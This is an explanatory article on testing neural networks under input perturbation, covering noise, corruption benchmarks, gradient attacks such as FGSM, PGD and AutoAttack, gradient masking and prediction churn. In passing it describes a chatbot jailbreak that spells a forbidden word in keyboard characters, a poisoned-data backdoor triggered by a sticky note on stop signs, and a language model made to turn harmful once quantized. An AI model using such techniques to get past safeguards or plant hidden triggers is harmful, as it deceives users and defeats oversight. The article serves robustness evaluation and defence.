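# Neural network vulnerabilities under input perturbation, from training to deployment

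## What perturbing an input tests, and the stages of a model's life

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Such networks label photographs, read road signs, transcribe speech and write text. Engineers perturb, or alter, an input to check whether the output changes. They do this because a network can score very well on a standard test and still change its answer when someone shifts a few pixels, or rewords a question, in a way that should make no difference. How easily this happens depends partly on what data the developers collected, how they trained the model, and whether they later compressed it to fit on a phone.

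### From an input to an answer

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Mathematically, it is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵏ that takes a list of n numbers and returns k scores, one for each category. For an image, the numbers give the brightness of each pixel, with three numbers for a colour pixel. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many experiments, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784, and k is 10 because there are ten digits.

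The scores are called logits, and the model's answer is the option with the highest one. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck". Softmax gives about 62%, 38% and 0.1%. The margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong one, is 0.5. If altering the photograph lowers "cat" to 3.7 and raises "dog" to 3.9, the margin becomes −0.2 and the answer changes to "dog", even though neither logit has moved far. Large language models also produce logits. They take in text as short pieces called tokens and give a logit to every token that could come next.

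Training starts with the network's internal numbers, called weights, set to random values. For each labelled example, a loss function measures how badly the network did. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Developers hold back some examples as a test set, because a network might memorise the ones it trains on. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

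A test set of ten thousand images covers very few of the inputs a model could receive. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, calculate that even a 28-by-28 greyscale image, with 256 levels per pixel, can take 2⁶²⁷² different forms. Most of these are meaningless noise, but a huge number are near copies of some test image. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how the model handles these near copies, so perturbation testing runs the model on a sample of them.

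### Four ways to alter an input

Random noise doesn't depend on the picture or the model. A program adds a small random number to each pixel, much as a cheap camera sensor does in poor light.

Natural corruption also occurs without an attacker, but it has the structure of a real process, such as fog over a road scene. Sensor noise is strictly a natural corruption too, but testers tend to treat it separately because it is easy to specify. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 image classifiers using artificial rain and fog, shadows, rotations, and shifts in brightness and contrast.

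A worst-case change is found by searching for the alteration that increases a particular model's error the most, often using the model's own gradients. An altered input that makes the model err is called an adversarial example. In an image, the change can look like faint noise, although the search determined the direction in which every pixel moves.

The last kind of perturbation is a rewording that keeps the meaning. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" should get the same answer. Text is hard to perturb because words can't be changed by small degrees, as the brightness of a pixel can, and inserting one short word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, therefore require altered text to respect the meaning of the original.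 In one of their examples, a chatbot refuses a request containing a forbidden word but supplies the harmful information when the same word is drawn with keyboard characters. They put the semantic distance between the two prompts at zero, although their characters differ.

### How large a change counts as small

For images, testers fix the largest change they will allow, called the perturbation budget and written ε. They usually measure the change by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

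Suppose a picture has four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One alteration moves every pixel by 0.03, some up and some down. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.03 and its ℓ2 size is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Another alteration moves only one pixel, by 0.06, so its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes are both 0.06. An ℓ2 budget of 0.06 allows both alterations, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows only the first.

The ℓ2 size of a perturbation also depends on the number of pixels changed. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of a digital image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the budget and the distance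 measure.

Fog and rain do not fit this scheme well because they can change thousands of pixels by large amounts and still leave the scene easy to recognize. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that realistic corruptions are usually not bounded in any such distance.

### The 2013 finding

People had fooled simpler classifiers before. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea from a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li to work in 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to construct inputs that fool a model. Szegedy's group named these inputs "adversarial examples" in its paper.

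In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 distance, that would make a network f output f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and made the network err. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered photograph in one figure an ostrich.

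Their experiments on digits show that the direction of a change can matter far more than its size, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. One small network misclassified 2% of unaltered test digits. Random noise of size 0.06 raised that to 2.2%, while changes found by the search, averaging 0.062 in size, raised it to 100%. Even under random noise of size 1, as large as the whole brightness scale, a classifier identified 51% of the digits correctly, though a person could hardly read them.

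Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the alterations worked only on the network they were made for. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained a network on each, and fed the second network the images they had altered to fool the first. It got 5.9% of them wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was modest, but when they enlarged the alterations to size 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half as the first, got 26% wrong at the original size and 98% at the larger one. These were small networks and an easy task, so the percentages do not carry over to other models. But the effect, now called transferability, means that an attacker who cannot see inside a model can practise on a substitute they build themselves.

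### The worst input and the likely input

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget of some original. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes between asking whether the ball contains any input that makes the model err and asking what share of its inputs do. Zhao connects the first question with security and the second with reliability and safety. The first matters for security because an attacker needs only one failing input and will search for it. The weather alters a delivery robot's inputs without being aimed at making the model fail, so the share of inputs that cause errors is more relevant there.

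Defining the share also requires a probability distribution over the perturbations. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness at an input x as the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ is drawn from that distribution within the ball. A variant in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the prediction to match the true label, so consistently wrong predictions don't count as robust.

Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models and measured both properties. The table shows three of them, all ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The noise column covers uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per value and counts only images the model classified correctly without noise, while the attack column counts all test images.

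| Training method | Right on clean images | Correct answers kept under random noise | Right under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| On randomly noisy images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The ordinary model is dependable under noise, so an engineer who tested it with noise alone would miss its vulnerability to the attack. Training on noisy images improved the noise score but not robustness to the attack. Adversarial training improved both, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by eleven points.

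The noise figures may leave out rare errors, because Zhang and colleagues drew only 100 random perturbations per image. If one in ten thousand perturbations of an image causes an error, a sample of 100 will contain no errors 99 times in 100. The figures also depend on the choice of distribution. With the radius widened to 0.12, the ordinary model kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 31% under Gaussian noise.

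Schwerdtner and colleagues carry the distinction over to risk. In the worst-case version one takes, for each input, the greatest damage that any allowed perturbation could cause, and averages over inputs. In the likely-case version one averages over the perturbations too, weighting each by its probability:

risk = average over inputs x, and over perturbations δ, of L(f(x + δ))

Here L is the damage the output causes. Missing a pedestrian on the road should count for more than missing one on the pavement. Their example is a car's vision system in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign. To use invented numbers, if fog affects 10% of images and causes errors in 5% of those, it contributes 5 errors per thousand images. Tampering that affects 0.1% of images and always succeeds contributes 1 error per thousand, so fog deserves attention first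 if each error does equal damage.

The weak point of that calculation is the 0.1%, because a probability measured before anyone had a reason to attack may be useless afterwards. Fog does not become more frequent because a classifier handles it badly, whereas an attacker who finds a weakness can reuse it and tell others. Berghoff and colleagues similarly observe that adversarial examples seldom occur by chance but can be found efficiently by searching.

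*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst perturbation as overly conservative, and includes a method that requires correct answers on most perturbations in the ball instead of all of them. Real attackers do not always search for the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring without optimisation. Cropping can easily exceed a budget of 8/255, so a model could be perfect inside the norm ball and still misclassify a cropped page. A sensible choice of test depends on who, if anyone, gains when the model errs, and what that person can change.

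### The stages of a model's life

Both kinds of failure can originate long before anyone uses a model. Berghoff and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security divide the life cycle into planning, data acquisition, training, testing and operation, and note that real projects repeat these stages many times.

At the planning stage there is no model to perturb. Developers write a specification of which inputs they expect, including odd cases, and how accurate and robust the system must be. An observer can check whether the specification names any perturbations. Developers may also choose a ready-made network as a starting point, in which case they inherit whatever somebody did to it earlier.

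During data acquisition, the training examples and their labels can be changed. Much of the damage is accidental; Berghoff and colleagues cite data sets with up to 30% wrong labels. They also illustrate a deliberate attack, in which someone adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note attached, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies any that carry the note, which is the trigger. Measuring accuracy on ordinary test data will not reveal this, so inspection at this stage means spot-checking labels and recording where the data came from.

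An insider can observe the most during training. The developer has the loss, the gradients and saved versions of the network from different points in training, and can perturb the same inputs at each version to track how sensitivity develops. An attacker with access can change the training settings or the weights directly.

Language models go through more stages than the 2020 scheme allows for. Vassilev and colleagues describe pre-training on large amounts of internet text, then fine-tuning on model answers written by people, then reinforcement learning from human preferences. Compression follows, often by quantization, which stores 32-bit numbers in 8 or even 4 bits. Each step produces a new set of weights, so a tester can give the same inputs to the versions before and after it and compare their answers one by one. This comparison is worth making because, as Vassilev and colleagues report,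 rounding errors from quantization can weaken robustness, and an attacker can prepare a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantizes it.

At the testing stage, the developer can apply all four kinds of perturbation with full access to logits and gradients. Berghoff and colleagues describe the assurance a test set gives as heuristic. A good score is not a formal proof of correctness or robustness, and a network can score well by relying on a coincidence in the data, such as a caption that happens to accompany one type of sign.

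In operation, some perturbations occur naturally, such as dirt on a lens or an unusual viewing angle, and attackers may add their own. Observation also becomes harder, because the operator sees inputs and outputs but seldom the correct answers, and an outsider may see only the answers to their own queries. The model may also keep changing. Berghoff and colleagues warn that if developers continue training it on new data, any robustness result holds only for the version they tested. They suggest repeating the evaluation at regular checkpoints, which may take considerable resources.

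## How perturbations are generated, from random noise to worst-case search

Methods for altering an input differ mainly in how much they use the model being tested. Random noise doesn't use it at all, while the strongest attacks query the model or calculate its gradients hundreds or thousands of times for a single image. These attacks find errors that weaker methods miss, so the same model's measured robustness usually falls as testing improves.

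### Random noise

Gaussian noise is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. The model's error changes a little with each draw, so a tester has to repeat the test and summarise the results.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a summary called θ-robustness. For a fixed σ, they add noise to a whole data set, measure the network's mean squared error, and repeat with fresh noise. They then take θ to be the smallest number for which

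P(error under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

Levene and Harris set α to 0.05, so about 95% of noisy runs have an error no larger than θ. For classifiers, they measure error with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right category and 0 for the rest). They halve the sum so that a completely wrong prediction scores 1. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

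They tested small networks on five data sets: yearly US cancer death rates (31 values), flu vaccination rates in 31 countries, 237 heart disease records, 569 breast tumour records, and 1,000 MNIST digits. They raised the noise level σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, scaling the noise to the spread of each input feature. A robustness curve plots the ratio of the bound θ to the noise-free error against σ. With noise on every pixel, the MNIST curve reached 2 at a σ of about 0.15. The breast tumour curve reached 2 at 0.30, and the heart disease curve was still just below 2 at σ = 1. All the curves closely fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that starts nearly flat, steepens, and levels off once noise dominates the input.

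These curves are easy to misread because the networks start with different errors. The noise-free Brier score is 0.014 for the MNIST network and 0.106 for the heart disease network, so the MNIST error can double and still be only about a quarter of the heart disease network's error on clean data. Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index that compares the shapes of the curves, ignoring their heights. The cancer deaths data set ranks as the most robust, although its error doubles at a σ of 0.055, a lower noise level than for any other data set. The doubling point is more useful than the index for deciding how much noise a system can tolerate.

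The bound covers the average error over a data set under one kind of noise. If ten of 1,000 images went from perfectly right to completely wrong, the Brier score would rise by only 0.01. θ is an estimate from sampled noise, and about one run in twenty can exceed it. The bound does not limit the damage from a perturbation found by deliberate search.

### Graded corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test built from changes that cameras, weather and file formats cause. The test applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 altered versions.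 The program that applies the corruptions varies their details where it can, for example by generating a new fog cloud for each image.

Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network that they use as a baseline. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

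CE(c) = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages a model's errors, as a percentage of AlexNet's, over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later network, had 66% of AlexNet's errors in fog and 89% under frosted-glass blur, and its mCE was 76.7%. On clean images it had only 55% of AlexNet's errors. A second version of the score first subtracts each model's clean error to isolate the decline caused by corruption. By that measure, networks had barely improved between AlexNet and ResNet, so the newer ones did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

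Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not necessarily perform well on another. They also built ImageNet-P, in which a photograph changes very slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often a model's prediction changed across the frames.

*SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for steering a model's internal representations, leaves out the highest severity, level 5, because the corruption often hides the object. If a person couldn't identify the object either, an error on that image is weak evidence against the model.

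### One step along the gradient

A tester who can calculate gradients can do far more damage than noise or fog. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to define the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

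x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered input, y the correct label, w the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Multiplying by the budget ε then moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss.

A model with two inputs is small enough to work by hand. Let its score be

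s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2

and let it answer "yes" when s is positive. At the input (0.50, 0.40) the score is 1.50 − 1.60 + 0.20 = 0.10, so the answer is "yes". Suppose that is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, and the score falls when x₁ decreases or x₂ increases, so the signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.03, the FGSM step gives (0.47, 0.43). The new score is 1.41 − 1.72 + 0.20 = −0.11, and the answer flips to "no".

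Random noise would probably have missed this, because shifting each input by a random amount of up to 0.03 in either direction turns the score negative only about 14% of the time. The gap between FGSM and random noise grows with the number of inputs. In a linear model with 784 inputs and weights of equal size, FGSM makes all 784 shifts push the score in the same direction. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is only about 28 times the effect of a single shift.

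For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the input, so FGSM's single large step only approximates the worst change. It still made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

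### Repeated steps within the budget

The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, and α is now the step size. Π stands for projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each input value so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range.

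In the two-input example, with α = 0.02, the first step leads to (0.48, 0.42) and a score of −0.04. The second would lead to (0.46, 0.44), but this moves both values by 0.04, more than the allowed 0.03, so projection brings them back to (0.47, 0.43). PGD ends where FGSM did because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network, later steps can change direction as the gradient changes, and they often reach inputs with a higher loss than FGSM does.

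PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it repeatedly, each time from a new random point inside the norm ball. For a handful of images they ran 100,000 restarts each, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on adversarial examples, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% under twenty steps. A tester who used only FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Even 45.8% is an upper limit, since a better search might find errors on more images but cannot remove the errors already found. Formal proofs give a lower limit.

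PGD's results also depend on its settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so running more steps doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger. In their version, Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. The attack begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

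### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a gradient attack fails because the gradient gives no useful direction, even though inputs that cause errors exist nearby. Suppose the two-input model first rounds each value to the nearest tenth. The input (0.54, 0.44) becomes (0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.10. Rounding removes any tiny change to either value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Yet (0.51, 0.47), which is within the same budget of 0.03, rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and scores −0.30, so the model's answer flips.

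Masking can also come from the scale of the logits. The cat photograph described earlier had logits of 4.1, 3.6 and −2.0. Multiplying all the model's logits by 1,000 doesn't change their ranking, so its answer to every input stays the same. But softmax now gives "cat" a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the others to 0. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so its gradient becomes zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they divided its logits by a constant, PGD found errors that it had previously missed.

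*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that masking was common in published work. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed by their developers to be robust to a white-box attacker, who knows the network's structure and weights. Seven relied on masking, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's developers had set.

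Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to each cause of masking. Where a defence includes a step such as rounding, the attack runs the model normally but calculates the gradient as if the step did nothing. In the example above, that restores the signs (−1, +1) and leads directly to (0.51, 0.47). Some defences alter the input at random before classifying it, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Others repeatedly adjust the input before classifying it, and the gradient can shrink to nothing or explode as it is calculated back through the repetitions, so the attack searches over a different set of variables that avoids the repeated calculation. One defence, which replaced each pixel value with a coarse code, fell to 0% accuracy when they tested it without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network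 kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it depended on masking.

They also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients succeed more often than attacks with it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
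- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The third is the easiest to check. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness scale can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, so if the model still classifies some images correctly under an unlimited attack, the attack isn't working properly.

Other researchers began to treat a clean result on these five checks as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the checks do not cover every case, and are particularly concerned about defences that add random noise inside a network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete. They also noted that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A failed attack therefore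 proves little unless there is separate evidence that the attack was competent.

### Searching without gradients

One way around gradient masking is to attack without gradients. Square Attack, one of the most efficient such methods, repeatedly makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeping each change only if the model's scores move closer to an error. Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image. It is a black-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's outputs but not its weights. Another way to attack without the weights is to make adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them to the target. This was less effective than a direct attack against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had 64.2% accuracy on examples made with seven PGD steps on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% when the same attack was run on the network itself.

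Gradient-free search is generally less efficient than a good gradient attack, but not always. On eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack found more errors than any of their gradient attacks. On the ninth, it tied with the best of them, with both reducing the network's accuracy to 0%.

### The AutoAttack ensemble

Since different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four into an ensemble called AutoAttack. It runs them in a fixed order and tries each one only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

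AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It then runs Auto-PGD again on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. In its basic form, DLR is the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph it is −0.5 ÷ 6.1, or about −0.08, even if all the logits are multiplied by 1,000. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of DLR and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong answers as targets. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

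Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and three defences from groups led by Matan Atzmon, Tianyu Pang and Chang Xiao. The perturbation budget was 8/255 or very slightly less. Figures are percentages of test images that the model still classified correctly.

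| Model | Clean images | Reported by its developers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

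The Pang model appears almost unaffected by the cross-entropy attack, but changing the loss function reduces its accuracy to zero. On the Xiao model, FAB found no errors, while Square Attack found more than any gradient method, which is a warning sign of masking. The Mądry model's three gradient results are within half a point of one another, and agreement between such different methods is better evidence of robustness than a single high score.

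Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. They chose its four component attacks themselves. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates that choice and compares the resulting ensemble with AutoAttack on leading defences.

### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

Published robustness figures are hard to compare if every team attacks its own model differently. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed rules. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance or 0.5 in ℓ2 distance for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ distance for ImageNet. The organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model, or mark the entry as unverified if they have only its developers' results. A separate ranking uses accuracy on common corruptions, averaged over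 types and severities.

The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model on which standard attacks are unreliable: those whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop while classifying. This leaves out some serious research, such as *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), in which Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues injected random noise into a middle layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Under a strong Auto-PGD attack, the network scored 0% without noise, 24% with plain noise and 55% with noise patterned on its own responses to attacks. Under Square Attack, the patterned noise had a much smaller advantage, and only at the largest budgets. Noise can improve what a network learns and also make its gradients less reliable, and it is hard to separate these two effects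 with a standard attack.

Even for models that qualify, developers can tune a defence to survive a fixed test. An adaptive attack is instead designed against a particular defence, based on how that defence works. RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, explains that such attacks are valuable but take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. RobustBench therefore does not require one for every leaderboard entry, but it invites anyone to submit them. If an outside attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the best known result.

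AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the Xiao model. When the organisers ran Square Attack on that model from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, so even a careful standard test had overstated its robustness by more than a factor of two.

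### Are these tests a guide to practice?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) argues that AutoAttack, the RobustBench leaderboard's main test, is a poor guide to real applications. It says changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple detector can spot them, and that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images do not carry over to larger ones.

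Lorenz and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and tested several attacks on it. They then gave the altered images to a detector that uses a Fourier transform to break each picture into coarse and fine patterns and looks for unusual amounts of either. They scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but the detector caught all of its images, so it scored 0%. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two attacks that look for the smallest change that works, scored 53% and 43%. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, AutoAttack scored 11%, and at 64 pixels only 4%. It remained easier to detect under smaller limits on how much the images could be changed. The 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that people can spot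 the alterations too.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Very small changes can fool an ordinary classifier, so an attack that seeks the smallest one barely alters the image, while AutoAttack's Auto-PGD can use the whole budget. Fooling networks trained to resist attacks, which make up most of the leaderboard, would take larger and more visible changes. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could search for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. Detection has failed in this way before. One of the nine conference papers that Athalye and colleagues examined proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples, and their attack reduced accuracy to 5%.

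Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes necessary but not sufficient, and state that a good score on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in real use. They want to find out which training methods work, and a strict test with a fixed budget is reasonable for that purpose. They also found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to do better on corrupted and newly collected images, but those images were small too, so this does not resolve the objection about image size. When they described the benchmark, its ℓ∞ rankings held 63 models for CIFAR-10 and only six for ImageNet.

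*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, uses FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack, because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy and left little to compare. The weaker attacks do separate such models, but the resulting scores measure how hard it is to find an error near each image. A model can therefore score well even if almost every image has an error nearby.

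## What accuracy hides about a model's behaviour

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both averages over a test set, so neither shows which questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly before an update and 90 after it. The update may have changed no answers, or it may have changed ten, making five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct. If the new version's ten errors are all on questions the old version got right, the two versions give different answers to 20 questions.

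The flip rate is the share of answers that differ between two conditions. In these three cases it is 0%, 10% and 20%. The conditions can be an input before and after a perturbation, or a model before and after a change such as quantization. Quantization can flip many answers while accuracy holds steady. The flip rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another, but it doesn't separate improvements from losses.

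### Comparing answers item by item

Churn is the flip rate between a model and its retrained replacement. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. At best, the successor keeps every correct answer and adds one per hundred, so churn is 1%. At worst, the two models share no errors, and churn is 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. Accuracy doesn't determine how far below that limit churn falls.

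Churn is a practical problem because other software often depends on a model's answers. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that changes that don't improve accuracy can still disrupt systems built around the earlier model. Training a second copy of the model helps locate the unstable answers. On all eight chemistry data sets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), disagreement between two training runs was a better guide to which predictions would flip on retraining than a single model's uncertainty was.

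Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group in the test set. If a model correctly classifies 855 of 900 images from one hospital and 45 of 100 from another, its overall accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 45%. This measure can detect failures concentrated in a small part of the data, provided the tester knows which groups to look for and has enough examples of each.

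Error consistency measures whether two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, make errors on the same items. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the standard formula:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) ÷ (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 90% accuracy, p_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The table applies the formula to 100 items, assuming the models give the same wrong answer wherever both are wrong.

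| Items both models get wrong | Flip rate | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 18% | 0 |
| 0 | 20% | −0.11 |

When two classifiers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.44 is the value expected if the second copied the first on 44% of items and answered the rest independently. When their accuracies differ, κ is harder to interpret because the difference limits how high it can go. If exactly one classifier is perfect, κ is always zero.

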